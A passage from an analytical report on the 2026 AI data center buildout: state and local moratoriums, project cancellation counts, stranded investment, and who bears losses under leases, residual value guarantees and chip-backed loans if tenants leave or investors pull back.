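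These advantages seem to be a side effect, since the largest technology companies fought the tariff and would have preferred cheaper terms for everyone, including their rivals. It is also not yet clear how many smaller companies the tariff has excluded. AEP Ohio reported the withdrawn requests in megawatts, and the total could come from a few large developers or many small ones.

In a pullback, minimum payments would give data center operators one more reason to rent out their chips cheaply. An operator that must pay for 85% of its grid capacity whether or not it uses it saves little on grid charges by switching its chips off. Cheap chip rentals would help any lab that still had money.

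Second, a company in trouble could get little for its grid connection. AEP Ohio lets a customer transfer up to a quarter of its capacity to another data center, but both must swear that no money changed hands beyond the cost of the transfer, and the new customer must meet the same collateral rules. A struggling neocloud might still find a buyer for its whole site, but if it only wanted to reduce its payments, it would have to give the capacity away, most likely to a company with good credit.

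## Local and state bans on new data centers

A company that can meet a utility's terms still needs permission to build, which became harder to get in 2026. New York stopped processing some permits, cities and counties in most states adopted pauses, and local voters backed restrictions almost everywhere they could vote on them. These measures have stopped many projects, but they have destroyed far less value than the reported totals suggest, and they may have raised the value of finished data centers.

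### New York's pause

On July 14, 2026, New York Governor Kathy Hochul signed Executive Order No. 62, the first statewide data center moratorium in the United States. It halts work on discretionary environmental permits, which state officials are free to refuse, for building or expanding any data center that can use 50 MW or more. This threshold is a quarter of the power of Van Nieuwerburgh's representative training campus, so the order covers any site large enough to train a frontier model.

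The pause lasts until the state's Department of Public Service finishes studying the industry's effects on power, water, air and noise. Hochul expects this to take about a year, but *New York Just Pressed Pause on Large Data Center Permitting* (2026), a summary by the law firm Foley & Lardner, notes that the order sets no deadline. Without one, a developer who wants to wait can't work out what waiting will cost.

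Sites used mainly for manufacturing, medical care, education or research are exempt. MeriTalk SLG's *New York pauses new hyperscale data centers for up to one year* adds that the research exemption covers quantum computing and the state's Empire AI consortium. A project can also go ahead if the state declared its application complete before July 14, or if it needs only local permits.

The order cites nearly 12 GW of requests waiting to connect to New York's grid in May, more than 8 GW of which had arrived in 2025. Many of them were probably speculative, like the ones AEP Ohio received. Bisnow's *N.Y. Governor Signs First Statewide Data Center Moratorium, Halting $10B Of Development* (2026) puts the halted development at $10 billion. That would pay for less than 1 GW even without chips, because the building and power works of the representative campus cost about $13 billion per gigawatt.

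When Hochul acted, a stricter bill, the Responsible Data Center Development Act, was pending. The legislature had passed it on June 4, by 44 votes to 16 in the Senate and 102 to 39 in the Assembly, according to Best Law Firms' *New York State Legislature Passes First-in-the-Nation Data Center Moratorium* (2026).

| | Executive order | Bill |
|---|---|---|
| Sites paused | 50 MW or more | 20 MW or more |
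| Length of pause | Until the state finishes its study | One year |
| Projects already under construction | Not exempt | Exempt |
| Lasting rules | Agencies will study grid costs and write guidance on community benefits | Renewable power, labor standards, new electricity and water rates, public hearings |

The lasting rules could matter more than the moratorium. Sites of 5 MW or more would have to get a third of their electricity from renewable sources from 2030, two-thirds from 2035 and 90% from 2040, according to TechInformed's *New York may temporarily freeze new large data centers*. A building designed to last 25 years would have to meet all three targets. The state's Business Council called the moratorium "unnecessary and damaging." The bill was on its way to Governor Hochul on December 2 (Dalban, 2026, *New York Lawmakers Say the State's Data Center Moratorium Doesn't Go Far Enough*).

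### Maine, local pauses and the November votes

Maine almost became the first state to pause new data centers. In the spring, its legislature approved an 18-month pause on those above 20 MW, but Governor Janet Mills vetoed it after lawmakers refused to exempt a redevelopment project in the town of Jay. *New York's Moratorium Marks a New Phase in Data Center Politics* (Data Center Watch, 2026) notes that Maine still ended its tax incentives for data centers. Losing those incentives might matter more to a developer than an 18-month wait. Legislators in 14 states have introduced bills to restrict new data centers, but by July only New York had a statewide pause.

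Cities and counties have acted faster. *Coming to a county near you* (Aton, 2026) reports that by August, at least one local government in most states had moved to pause construction, usually while officials wrote standards. Many local governments now act before any developer has applied, according to *Briefing 09/24/2026* (Data Center Watch, 2026).

On November 3, voters favored limits on data centers in 40 of 41 local contests, according to *Voters favored limiting data center development* (Bonatesta, 2026), written for Ballotpedia, an elections encyclopedia. Voters approved five full bans, twelve partial bans, three six-month moratoriums (all in Maine) and seven other restrictions. In the other 13 contests, they rejected measures that favored data centers. Nine of the 40 results were non-binding, so the total overstates how much the law changed, but the results leave little doubt about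 opinion in the places that voted.

Ohio had 21 of the measures. Four towns there banned data centers using more than 25 MW, the size at which AEP Ohio's tariff also begins, according to *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states* (Trapnell, 2026). In an October poll by Bowling Green State University, 71% of Ohioans favored a temporary ban on new construction. Places that put data centers on the ballot are probably more hostile to them than average, but the poll suggests that opposition extends well beyond those places.

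The elections for governor may matter more than the local votes. *Data Centers Were on the Ballot Across the US, and They Lost* (Ruddock, 2026) reports that the incoming governors of Georgia and Maine have called for pauses, and that Governor-elect Gina Hinojosa of Texas urged the outgoing governor to impose one until the legislature could meet. A pause in Texas would affect far more planned AI capacity than New York's. But campaign promises are weak evidence of what will happen. Hinojosa asked for a temporary pause, and when the legislature meets in January, Democrats will control the Texas House but not the Senate.

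### What the cancellation counts measure

At least three organizations count the data center projects that opponents have stopped: Data Center Watch, a project of the AI security firm 10a Labs; Heatmap Pro, a research service; and Relae, formerly Carbon Direct, which sells climate services.

| Period | Compiled by | What it counts | Projects | Announced size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 10a Labs | Blocked or delayed | 48 | $156 billion |
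| 2025 | Heatmap Pro | Canceled | 25 | 4.7 GW |
| January–March 2026 | 10a Labs | Blocked or delayed | 75 | $130 billion |
| April–June 2026 | 10a Labs | Blocked or delayed | 45 | $68 billion |
| July–September 2026 | Relae | Canceled | 16 | $64 billion |

A blocked project has been refused, or its developer has abandoned it, while a delayed project may still open after a hearing, lawsuit or moratorium ends. The totals in Data Center Watch's *Q1 2026* (2026) and the second-quarter count in TechSpot's *AI data center boom hits growing resistance* (2026) combine blocked and delayed projects. Johnson (2026), in *Data center cancellations in Q3 doubled*, reports that Relae counts only projects that stopped because of community opposition. McLaren (2026) gives the value of these projects in *Data center cancellations double*.

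Adding the three quarters of 2026 would give 136 projects and $262 billion, but these totals would mean little because the same project can be counted more than once. A $10 billion campus that opponents delayed in February, held up again in May and defeated in August could appear in all three counts and add $30 billion to the total. The apparent fall from 45 projects to 16 is also misleading, because it comes from a switch to a narrower definition. By Relae's own count, cancellations more than doubled from seven in the same quarter of 2025.

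The fall from 75 projects to 45 is more informative because one organization produced both counts. Data Center Watch had described the first quarter as a lasting shift rather than a temporary spike. The next quarter was much quieter but still far above the 2025 average. 10a Labs sells detailed versions of its reports and so benefits from public interest in the subject, but the other two counts also show a steep rise. Heatmap Pro counted six cancellations in 2024 and 25 in 2025, and Fortune's *Communities are blocking billions in data centers* (2026) reports more than 20 in the first quarter of 2026 alone.

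Construction has kept growing anyway. In August, Industrial Info Resources' *Data Center Capex Grows in U.S., But Some Cracks Start to Appear* found that actual and planned spending on US data centers was still surging. The $64 billion that Relae counted is about 30% of what Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta spent worldwide in the same quarter. But developers would have spent it over several years, and some will spend it at other sites.

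Gizmodo's *Data Center Project Cancellations Quadrupled in 2025 as Locals Fight Back* (2026) compares the 4.7 GW that Heatmap Pro counted as canceled in 2025 with a forecast that US data centers will need 106 GW by 2035. The canceled capacity is about 4% of the forecast, but this compares one year of cancellations with the industry's total demand a decade later. Ten such years would remove 47 GW. On the other hand, the single SB Energy project that signed up with AEP in Ohio would draw more than twice as much power as all the projects canceled in 2025.

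Projects also fail to start for reasons other than local opposition. In February, up to 11 GW of the capacity due to open worldwide in 2026 showed no sign of construction, according to a Sightline Climate report covered in Axios' *Global AI data center boom hits delays* (2026). Data centers typically take 12 to 18 months to build, so most of that capacity was already late. Sightline attributed the delays to shortages of power and grid equipment as well as local resistance. Developers who are waiting years for a substation may also blame local opposition for the delay.

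### How much money a ban strands

Most of a canceled project's announced value is unspent. Suppose the developer of the $8.2 billion representative campus has spent $300 million when the county refuses permission: $60 million on land, $40 million on design and lawyers, and $200 million on transformers and other electrical equipment. If the land resells for half its price, the design work is worthless, and the equipment goes to another site at a 10% discount, the developer loses $90 million, or about 1% of the announced value.

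The amounts are invented, but developers do buy the chips, the largest expense, near the end. Equipment resells well during a shortage, but the same transformers might sell for much less in a slump, when other developers are canceling too.

A ban that arrives during construction does more damage. If the developer had finished half of the $2.2 billion building, it would have sunk another $1.1 billion into a structure with almost no other use. New York's order could have this effect. DLA Piper's *Executive Order pauses DEC permits for data centers in New York* (2026) warns that the order has no exemption for projects already under construction. A developer that had started work with local permits but still needed a state permit would have to stop and wait while paying interest on a half-finished shell. The bill, though stricter overall, would treat that developer more leniently.

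The order also applies to expansions. A company that bought land and built a substation for four halls, but has opened only one, could be left with a substation far too large for that hall. A town that bans data centers before anyone has proposed one strands almost no investment.

Owners of finished sites may gain from a ban. When demand for space exceeds what is available, rents rise until some customers drop out. If a 10% rise in rent cuts demand by 5%, a 3% shortage of space raises rents by about 6%. The gain should go mainly to owners of buildings and grid connections rather than owners of chips, because companies can ship chips to another state.

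New York's order alone is unlikely to create a national shortage of that size. Even the whole 12 GW queue is 7% of the 183 GW that Van Nieuwerburgh expects the country to complete by 2032, and the order delays projects without canceling them. Customers who need computing close to New York City might pay more, but labs can train models elsewhere.

The scarcity created by bans gives owners of existing data centers only limited protection. A hall built for older racks may need more power to stay competitive, and a ban on expansion could prevent its owner from adding any. Higher rents also depend on strong demand. If AI companies stopped renting, a site's permit would be worth little, since hardly anyone would want to build a competing site.

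### Where blocked projects go

Some developers build despite local opposition. Residents of Saline, Michigan, voted against a $16 billion data center, and construction began weeks later, according to Fortune. Other developers have sued to revive blocked projects, and TechRadar's *$130 billion worth of AI data center projects were cancelled or delayed* (2026) reports that some have won. A quarter-end count of blocked projects can therefore include campuses that later open on the original site.

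In June, Fortune (2026) reported that data center projects were spreading from Northern Virginia and Northern California to rural communities. Miquel Vila, who runs Data Center Watch, said public meetings there were more heated because residents had seldom dealt with anything so large. By Data Center Watch's count, the number of active opposition groups more than doubled in the first quarter of 2026, when they covered 49 states. Moving to a new area gives a developer another chance at a permit, but it also spreads the dispute over data centers to places that had none.

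This evidence shows a general shift but doesn't track individual projects from one town to the next. Developers were already moving to West Texas and Louisiana for power and cheap land, so it is also hard to tell how much of the shift is due to local opposition. A developer that applied in several places at once may lose one permit and build the same campus at its second choice, in which case the country loses no capacity.

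Building abroad would avoid opposition from American voters but not the shortages, since the delays Sightline found were worldwide. A foreign site also needs power, permits and political support, so most developers would probably find it easier to move to another American county. That could change if Texas and several other large states imposed long pauses at the same time.

### What the host community could lose

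A community that accepts a data center also takes a financial risk. If a county taxes land, buildings and equipment at 1% of their book value, the representative campus pays $82 million in its first year but only $21 million in its sixth if nobody has replaced the chips. A county that hired teachers based on the first payment would then have to find the other $61 million elsewhere.

On these assumptions, the chips provide 58% of the revenue over the first five years. Counties that don't tax equipment receive less revenue, but it is steadier. Tax breaks increase the risk because they usually cover the early years, when the campus is worth most. A county that waives equipment taxes for five years gives up all the revenue from the first set of chips, and collects equipment tax only if the owner buys a second set. States can lose revenue too. Ruddock cites a projection that Texas' sales tax exemption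 for data centers will cost about $3.3 billion.

The owner of an abandoned data center campus is responsible for the cost of removing it, but that owner is often a special-purpose vehicle, a separate legal entity that owns one project and borrows against it. If the entity goes bankrupt, its lenders can sell the chips and transformers. The county may be left with an empty building, fuel tanks and unpaid taxes, and the company that rented the site may owe the county nothing.

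In November, voters in Perry, Ohio, addressed part of this problem by requiring developers of very large data centers to give the community a financial guarantee, but only if they want certain tax incentives. The rule's value depends on the size of the guarantee and on who backs it. A deposit or a bank's promise would survive the developer's bankruptcy, but a promise from the project's own special-purpose vehicle would not.

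Hochul's order asks New York officials to study an insurance pool, funded by data centers, that would help protect other electricity customers if a project left them with unneeded equipment. A pool can handle a single failure better than one company's collateral can. Like the tariffs, it would be weakest in an investment pullback, when the surviving members would resist paying more. As described, the pool would protect electricity customers but would not pay for clearing a site.

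### Which labs bans would slow

Bans slow some labs more than others. The size limits of 20 to 50 MW exempt small operators but restrict the campuses that frontier labs need. Among those labs, bans favor the ones whose companies already have large sites with permits and power. New York's order does this explicitly by letting completed applications proceed. Even if nobody could build another campus, Google could get more computing from the same electricity by putting newer chips into its existing halls, which a new competitor without any halls could not do.

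OpenAI and Anthropic could still rent computing capacity, but they would pay more and might have to bid against AI labs owned by the companies they rent from. OpenAI looks more exposed because its plans rely heavily on campuses that its partners have yet to finish. Anthropic rented SpaceX's Colossus 1 when it was already running, and a construction ban would not prevent such deals.

Large companies can also spread the risk. If each proposed site has a one-in-four chance of being blocked, a neocloud with a single project has a 25% chance of losing all its new capacity. A hyperscaler with eight similar projects would lose two on average, but its chance of losing more than half is under 3% if the decisions are independent. They are not independent under a statewide ban, so a ban is a much greater threat than local refusals to a company that has concentrated its sites in one state.

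However, money doesn't always help. Aton thinks hyperscalers find local politics harder than state politics because they have to lobby hundreds of governments, each with its own rules. Ruddock reports that a network of political groups, funded by donors including OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, spent millions on the midterms and achieved little. Still, a large company that loses in one town can afford to try others, which a small company often can't.

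So far, bans have mostly delayed projects or moved them elsewhere in the United States, which affects particular companies more than the pace of AI. But long pauses in Texas, Georgia and Ohio would slow the growth of compute. Labs would still have plenty of money to compete for what remained, and hyperscalers would already own most of the good sites.

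## Who loses when a data center loses its tenant

Permits and grid connections are worth little once nobody wants to rent the building. Lenders financed many large AI campuses only because a rich company promised to cover part of the loss if the sole tenant left. The terms of those promises determine whether the tenant, the owners, a chipmaker or a pension fund loses money on an empty campus.

### How Meta financed Hyperion

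Hyperion is a data center campus of about 2 GW that Meta is building in northeastern Louisiana. Meta owned all of it until October 2025, when it sold 80% to funds managed by Blue Owl Capital, a private credit firm (private credit is lending by investment funds instead of banks). The joint venture, named Beignet, then borrowed $27 billion. Van Nieuwerburgh values the project at about $30 billion, so debt paid for roughly 90% of it, compared with 25% on Meta's own balance sheet.

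Van Nieuwerburgh puts Blue Owl's contribution for its 80% stake at about $2.5 billion, while Verdict reports that Blue Owl provided around $7 billion in cash and that Meta took $3 billion out. Borrowed money may explain the difference, since Meta said at the time that debt would fund part of what Blue Owl raised. By Van Nieuwerburgh's figures, the owners have only about $3 billion of their own money in the project, and a 10% fall in the project's value would wipe that out.

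Lenders accepted so much debt because Meta gave them a residual value guarantee, a promise to pay the shortfall if the campus is worth less than an agreed minimum when Meta leaves. According to Bloomberg Law's *Meta's Backstop Is Linchpin for $26 Billion AI Data-Center Deal* (2025), the guarantee helped start a bidding war among lenders. S&P rated the debt A+, one notch below Meta itself. Fortune (2025) reported that Pimco's funds bought about $18 billion of it and BlackRock more than $3 billion.

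Meta pays for this arrangement through its rent. The debt yields 6.58%, at least one percentage point more than Meta would have paid to borrow directly. The extra interest adds up to more than $5 billion over the life of the debt. In return, Meta keeps the debt off its balance sheet. Van Nieuwerburgh thinks the benefit far outweighs the cost, because investors value Meta as a fast-growing software company and might value it less if it looked like an owner of heavy infrastructure.

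Meta's five consecutive four-year leases run from 2029 to 2049, when the debt matures. Meta can leave at each renewal date, and it can also give up just part of the campus. Its rent for the first four years comes to about $12.3 billion. *AI's financial engineering could turn a tech bust into a credit crisis* (Schmedders, 2026) cites Van Nieuwerburgh's estimate that the venture will have $1.12 available for every $1 of debt payments, so if that cash fell by 11%, the venture could not pay in full.

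### If Meta leaves in 2033

The guaranteed value starts at about $28 billion and falls over time. This example assumes the value will have fallen to $25 billion by the first renewal in 2033, and that an empty campus sells for $10 billion. If the venture repays its debt in equal yearly installments from 2029, it will still owe about $24 billion at that renewal.

1. Meta stops paying rent, which averaged about $3.1 billion a year. It takes its chips with it, assuming it bought them itself, as hyperscalers generally do in leased buildings.
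2. The venture sells the campus for $10 billion.
3. Meta pays the venture $15 billion, the difference between the sale price and the guaranteed value.
4. The venture repays its lenders $24 billion.
5. The owners divide the last $1 billion. Blue Owl's funds get $0.8 billion, and Meta gets $0.2 billion.

The result changes if the campus sells well, or if Meta itself is in trouble.

| $ billion | Campus sells for 30 | Campus sells for 10 | Campus sells for 10 and Meta can pay only 5 |
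|---|---|---|---|
| Meta pays under the guarantee | 0 | 15 | 5 |
| Lenders receive (they are owed 24) | 24 | 24 | 15 |
| Blue Owl's funds receive | 4.8 | 0.8 | 0 |
| Meta receives as co-owner | 1.2 | 0.2 | 0 |

The lenders are therefore relying mainly on Meta. That looks safe today because Meta has more than $82 billion in cash and securities. But if demand for AI collapsed, the campus would lose value just as Meta's finances weakened.

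The guarantee could also leave lenders with a loss even if Meta can pay. According to Meta's filings, the payment is based on the campus's "then-current value", not its sale price. If appraisers valued the empty campus at $12 billion and the best offer was $10 billion, Meta would owe $13 billion, and the lenders would be $1 billion short.

A mild surplus of computing capacity probably wouldn't make Meta leave. Suppose it could renew at the same rent and leave in 2037 instead of 2033, when the guaranteed value is $21 billion and the campus would sell for $8 billion. It would pay $12.3 billion in rent and $13 billion under the guarantee, or $25.3 billion in all, compared with $15 billion if it left in 2033. Renewing would make sense if four more years' use of the campus were worth at least the $10.3 billion difference to Meta. If only some of the halls were worth the extra cost, Meta could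 keep those and give up the rest.

### Obligations outside the balance sheet

Meta has recorded no liability for the guarantee. The accounting rules allow this, as Moody's explains in *Hyperscalers' reported AI-related lease commitments may understate economic risk* (2026). A company counts the rent for a renewal period as a liability only if it is "reasonably certain" to renew, which Moody's takes to mean a probability above 70%. It counts a payment under this kind of guarantee only if it will probably end the lease and the building will probably be worth less than the guaranteed value. A company with a 60% chance of renewing therefore counts neither the rent nor the guarantee payment.

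Van Nieuwerburgh objects that one of the two costs is certain to arise. That slightly overstates the problem, because Meta could leave and owe nothing if the campus had kept its value, though in that case the debt would never have been at risk.

At the end of 2025, the hyperscalers' unstarted leases ($662 billion of the $969 billion they had signed) alone exceeded the companies' debt, even by Moody's measure, which already includes leases in progress. Later counts are larger and cover more kinds of promise:

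- Axios' *Why Big Tech's AI spending is bigger than you think* (2026) reports a Morgan Stanley count from August. It found $1.1 trillion of leases yet to begin at the hyperscalers, and $1.7 trillion of purchase commitments at the hyperscalers, Nvidia and Broadcom.
- Lichtenberg (2026), in *The Fed's first close look at the AI buildout finds $3 trillion*, covers a November report by the US Federal Reserve on the same seven companies. The Fed counted more than $1 trillion of unstarted leases, and more than $2 trillion of guarantees and contracts that require payment whether or not the buyer takes the goods.
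- Bloomberg reported in August that AI companies had about $70 billion of guarantees outside their balance sheets, according to 龙, in *AI债务狂潮背后*, a Chinese account of the story.
- In September, 金融界's *AI债务风险比想象更高！科技巨头3000亿美元"表外担保"暗藏在脚注里* (2026) put the guarantees that US technology companies had given over the past year at up to $300 billion.

The last two figures are only a month apart. A $105 billion guarantee from Nvidia, announced two days after Bloomberg's story, accounts for less than half of the difference between them, so the September count must also use a broader definition.

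The $3 trillion is the Fed's undiscounted sum of future payments. It is not a forecast of losses, because most of the money will buy something useful, such as chips or ten years' use of a building. Guarantees are a small part of the total but the best measure of exposure to stranded assets, because they cost money only when an asset has lost value or a tenant has failed. Even so, Meta would owe the full $28 billion on Hyperion only if the campus became worthless on its first day.

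### Loans secured on chips

A lender financing chips has to rely mainly on the customer's contract because chips lose value so quickly, whereas a building may well outlast a 20-year loan. In a typical deal, a special-purpose vehicle borrows money to buy chips and repays the loan from what the customer pays to use them. If the customer stops paying, the lenders can take the chips and rent or sell them to somebody else.

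CoreWeave raised $7.5 billion of debt about two years ago from funds run by Blackstone, Magnetar and Carlyle, and from CDPQ, a Canadian pension manager. Microsoft supplied about two-thirds of CoreWeave's revenue in 2025. Schmedders found that one of CoreWeave's loans runs about 24 months longer than the average customer contract backing it.

Suppose a neocloud buys $1 billion of chips with an $800 million loan, repayable in five equal yearly installments, and its customer signs for three years. When the contract ends, the neocloud still owes $320 million. If it can't find another customer and the chips sell for $200 million, its shareholders get back none of the $200 million they put in. The lenders lose $120 million, unless they also have a claim on the company's other assets.

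Microsoft would owe nothing in this example because it had kept its contract to the end. The Khaleej Times describes three-to-five-year neocloud contracts as a way for large technology companies to get computing power without committing for decades. Microsoft has agreed to deals with the neoclouds Nebius and Nscale, worth $17 billion and $23 billion. A neocloud and its lenders bear the risk that nobody wants the data center after the contract ends, whereas Meta bears most of that risk at Hyperion.

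### A large company's guarantee for a smaller tenant

A young AI company can't offer lenders credit as strong as Meta's, but a richer company can guarantee its rent. *Financing the AI Infrastructure Boom*, a guide to data center litigation by the law firm Quinn Emanuel, gives the example of a deal between Google, Fluidstack and TeraWulf. TeraWulf owns the site, Fluidstack, a neocloud, rents it, and Google backs the lease.

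*Alphabet's data center backstops nearly triple to $48B* (Sean, 2026) reports that Google's parent, Alphabet, had guaranteed $48 billion of other companies' data center leases by the end of September, up from $16.9 billion nine months earlier. It had promised another $27.7 billion, including $10 billion for Crux AI, its computing venture with Blackstone. If a tenant defaults, Alphabet pays the rent and, in some deals, the power bill. It can then use the space itself or rent it to someone else.

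Suppose a tenant signs a ten-year lease at $100 million a year and fails after three years. Google then finds a new tenant at $60 million a year. The failed company's shareholders lose their investment. Google loses $40 million a year, or $280 million over the remaining seven years. The landlord still receives the full rent, so its lenders lose nothing unless Google fails too.

Alphabet could easily afford this. If every covered tenant defaulted at once and the $48 billion fell due evenly over ten years, Alphabet would owe $4.8 billion a year, about 3% of the cash its operations now generate. It would also gain control of many data centers without buying a company or seeking antitrust approval. This somewhat supports the view that a pullback would concentrate compute, though Google would pay rents agreed during the boom.

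### Chipmakers that guarantee their own customers

Nvidia has promised that until 2032 it will buy any computing capacity CoreWeave can't sell. If Microsoft didn't renew its contract with CoreWeave, Nvidia would pay for the idle machines. Nvidia's shareholders would therefore take the first loss, and CoreWeave and its lenders would lose only what the promise didn't cover. Nvidia could use some of the capacity for its own research, but it would have to rent out the rest in a weak market.

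In August 2026, Nvidia agreed to a far larger guarantee, of up to $105 billion, for PORTS-Pike, a campus under construction in Ohio with OpenAI as its tenant. *Nvidia's $105bn Ohio guarantee covers buildings, not OpenAI* (Dina, 2026) explains that Nvidia is backing the value of the data centers, not OpenAI's rent. If OpenAI left and the buildings found another tenant at a good price, Nvidia might pay nothing.

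In exchange, OpenAI promised to use only Nvidia equipment there. According to Technopolis News' *Nvidia spells out when its data-center loan guarantees apply* (2026), the guarantee takes effect only once financing, land, power and the purchase of computing equipment are under way. It therefore wouldn't protect anyone who spent money on a campus that never reached that stage.

Broadcom has provided similar support, of about $29 billion, for chips leased to Anthropic. A special-purpose vehicle is using a $35 billion loan, arranged by Apollo and Blackstone, to buy the Google-designed TPUs, which Broadcom supplies. If Anthropic stopped paying, the vehicle would try to lease the TPUs to another customer or sell them, and Broadcom would cover a shortfall up to its limit. Borrowers usually repay chip loans within about five years, so Broadcom's exposure should shrink much faster than Meta's at Hyperion.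 However, Bank of America strategists estimate that the senior debt in Broadcom's program could reach $370 billion by mid-2029.

| Arrangement | First to lose | Next | Last |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hyperion | Blue Owl's funds and Meta, as owners | Meta, as guarantor | Bondholders |
| Chip loan with no guarantee | Neocloud's shareholders | Lenders | |
| Google's rent guarantee | Tenant's shareholders | Google | Landlord and its lenders |
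| Nvidia's promise to buy unsold capacity | Nvidia | CoreWeave's shareholders | CoreWeave's lenders |

A chipmaker's guarantee is weakest when lenders are most likely to need it, because customers would default in large numbers mainly when demand for computing, and therefore chip sales, were falling. Nvidia made a profit of $64.9 billion in the third quarter of 2026. At that rate, it could cover the whole OpenAI guarantee with less than two quarters' profit, but it might earn far less in a bust. Google and Meta have safer income because most of it comes from advertising.

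### Circular financing

Chipmakers also buy shares in customers that then use the money to buy their chips, an arrangement called circular financing. According to a summary of the Fed's November report by Yicai, a Chinese financial news outlet, chip designers' guarantees often come with such investments. The designers could therefore lose much more in a downturn than the liabilities on their balance sheets.

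Suppose a chipmaker invests $10 billion in an AI lab, and the lab spends it all on the chipmaker's chips, which cost $3 billion to make. The chipmaker reports $7 billion of profit and owns $10 billion of shares. If the lab then fails, the chipmaker writes off the shares. But it got its $10 billion back when the lab bought the chips, so overall it loses only the $3 billion it spent making them.

The chipmaker's shareholders could lose far more. If they expected those sales to recur every year and valued the company at 20 times its profit, the $7 billion in profit had added $140 billion to its market value, and much of that would disappear with the customer. If the chipmaker had guaranteed the lab's data center, it would also owe the lenders cash. It would then have less money and a lower share price with which to support its next customer, so one lab's failure could hurt other labs that had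 no dealings with it.

Losses can also pass from supplier to customer. In February 2026, AMD gave Meta a warrant to buy up to 160 million AMD shares for a penny each. Meta earns the right to more of the shares as it buys AMD's chips. *Meta, Adding It Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) treats the warrant as a discount on the chips. If AMD's share price fell, the discount would be worth less.

Some deals are less circular than they look. When Meta sold $37.5 billion of new shares in October, Nvidia, AMD and Broadcom indicated interest in buying up to $5 billion of them. They would have paid the same price as everyone else and made up at most 13% of the sale, so Meta probably didn't need their money to buy chips.

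Nvidia says it wants to reduce the problem by bringing in outside investors. In August it announced a $500 billion financing partnership with six US firms, including BlackRock and Goldman Sachs, and said it might guarantee up to 25% of residual value in some deals. Replacing much of Nvidia's own money with outside money would make the financing less circular, but it would also spread any losses to investors who had so far stayed out.

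### Whether the losses could become systemic

Van Nieuwerburgh identified five risks in March 2026:

- Most large campuses depend on one tenant, and those tenants depend on the same few AI developers.
- New equipment may make a data center obsolete before its owner has repaid the debt.
- Delays in getting power or permits can postpone or reduce income.
- A shortage of chips can leave a project with less computing capacity than its lenders had assumed.
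- High debt and complicated contracts can multiply a loss and hide who will bear it.

Tenant concentration and obsolescence are the risks most likely to empty a campus that is already running. Delays and chip shortages mostly threaten projects that haven't opened, whose lenders need the rent to start on time. The fifth risk, lax lending, increases the losses from the other four. Van Nieuwerburgh cites early evidence that some lenders now make data center mortgages to sell them on, which gives them less reason to check whether the borrower can pay.

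He nevertheless wrote that it would be "premature" to conclude that the sector poses systemic risk like that of past credit booms. The debt has since grown a good deal. By October, companies had issued more than $680 billion of debt for advanced computing, about five times as much as in all of 2023. The Fed estimates that the largest US banks have close to $1 trillion of exposure to large technology companies, data center developers, utilities and related borrowers. Of the 23 market contacts the Fed surveyed, 87% named AI as a risk to the financial system, up from 50% in May.

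Van Nieuwerburgh's caution still seems right about banks. Much of that $1 trillion is presumably ordinary lending to profitable companies, and banks' capital is near record highs. The survey is also very small, and its respondents had varied worries about AI, including cyberattacks and high share prices. Lenders outside the banking system may be more vulnerable. Fed Governor Michael Barr warned that opaque financing could make selloffs worse because "it is hard to know where risk resides."

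Schmedders describes how that could happen without any default. When S&P lowered its outlook on Meta to negative, it also lowered its outlook on the bonds for Hyperion and for a separate Meta campus in El Paso, Texas. An investor who had bought bonds in both projects to spread the risk was still depending on Meta for both. If several large customers cut their spending plans, many such bonds could lose value together, and lenders might refuse to fund new projects even though every tenant was still paying.

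### Which losses would stop construction

Investors can lose a great deal without any lab losing compute. If Hyperion's bonds fell by 20%, their holders would lose $5.4 billion on paper, while Meta would owe the same rent and use the same buildings. Pimco had sold about half of its holding by late October, before prices fell, so its buyers would bear some of that loss. The Fed finds that life insurers, high-yield bond funds and private credit vehicles hold the riskier parts of data center debt. Pension savers are also exposed through managers such as CDPQ.

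Even if a neocloud defaults, its chips may keep running. Lenders that seize the chips want to earn rent from them, and will usually keep renting to the existing customer if that customer can pay. A lab that rents from a bankrupt neocloud might face a new landlord and some disruption, but it has a good chance of keeping access to its machines.

Lenders' losses would slow construction by making the next project harder to finance. If lenders would fund only 70% of a $30 billion campus, instead of 90%, the owners would have to put in $9 billion instead of $3 billion. The same amount of owners' money would then build a third as many campuses. An interest rate three percentage points higher would add $810 million a year to the cost of a $27 billion loan, about a quarter of Hyperion's early rent. Neoclouds and independent developers would have to stop first, because they borrow for almost everything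 they build. Alphabet or Microsoft could pay for a smaller building program out of its own income.

The $15 billion guarantee payment in the example above is less than a fifth of Meta's cash and securities, and Meta would owe it only after deciding that it no longer needed the campus, so the payment would be more a result of Meta's pullback than a cause. A large guarantee payout by Nvidia or Broadcom could do more to stop others from building, because OpenAI and Anthropic rely on those companies' credit to finance new capacity. Moody's has already warned that a large increase in Broadcom's obligations would limit its financial flexibility.

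Anthropic can keep using its leased TPUs as long as it pays for them, even if the loan's investors have to sell at a loss. But if Broadcom stopped giving guarantees, Anthropic would need another backer for its next set of chips or have to pay much more to borrow without one.

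## How likely investors are to pull back

Warnings of an "AI crash" are hard to assess unless they specify what would fall, and by how much. It helps to estimate three outcomes separately:

- **A crash in AI share prices.** The shares of the large AI companies fall, as a group, at least 40% from their peak.
- **Spending that stops growing.** The five hyperscalers spend no more in one calendar year than in the year before.
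- **A deep cut.** Their yearly spending falls at least a third below its peak.

Share prices can crash without a deep cut in investment. Technology shares fell steeply until October 2022, but the hyperscalers' capital expenditure fell only 3%, from $155 billion in 2022 to $150 billion in 2023, according to *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition* (Wachter and Wachter, 2026). Spending rose 51% in 2024.

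### Forecasts and market odds

Few people who predict a bust give it a date and a probability. On October 10, 2026, the betting site Polymarket posted: "6% chance the AI bubble bursts by end of year." 24/7 Wall St.'s *Polymarket puts a 6% chance on the AI bubble bursting this year* (2026) treats this as a 94% chance that AI shares would hold up through December. But the post doesn't define a burst, and AI shares can fall a long way without the bubble bursting.

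The bet also covered only 82 days. If every later 82-day period carried the same risk, the chance of a burst would be about 24% over a year and 56% over three years. This extrapolation is crude, partly because bettors tend to overpay for long shots, but it shows that 6% was not especially reassuring.

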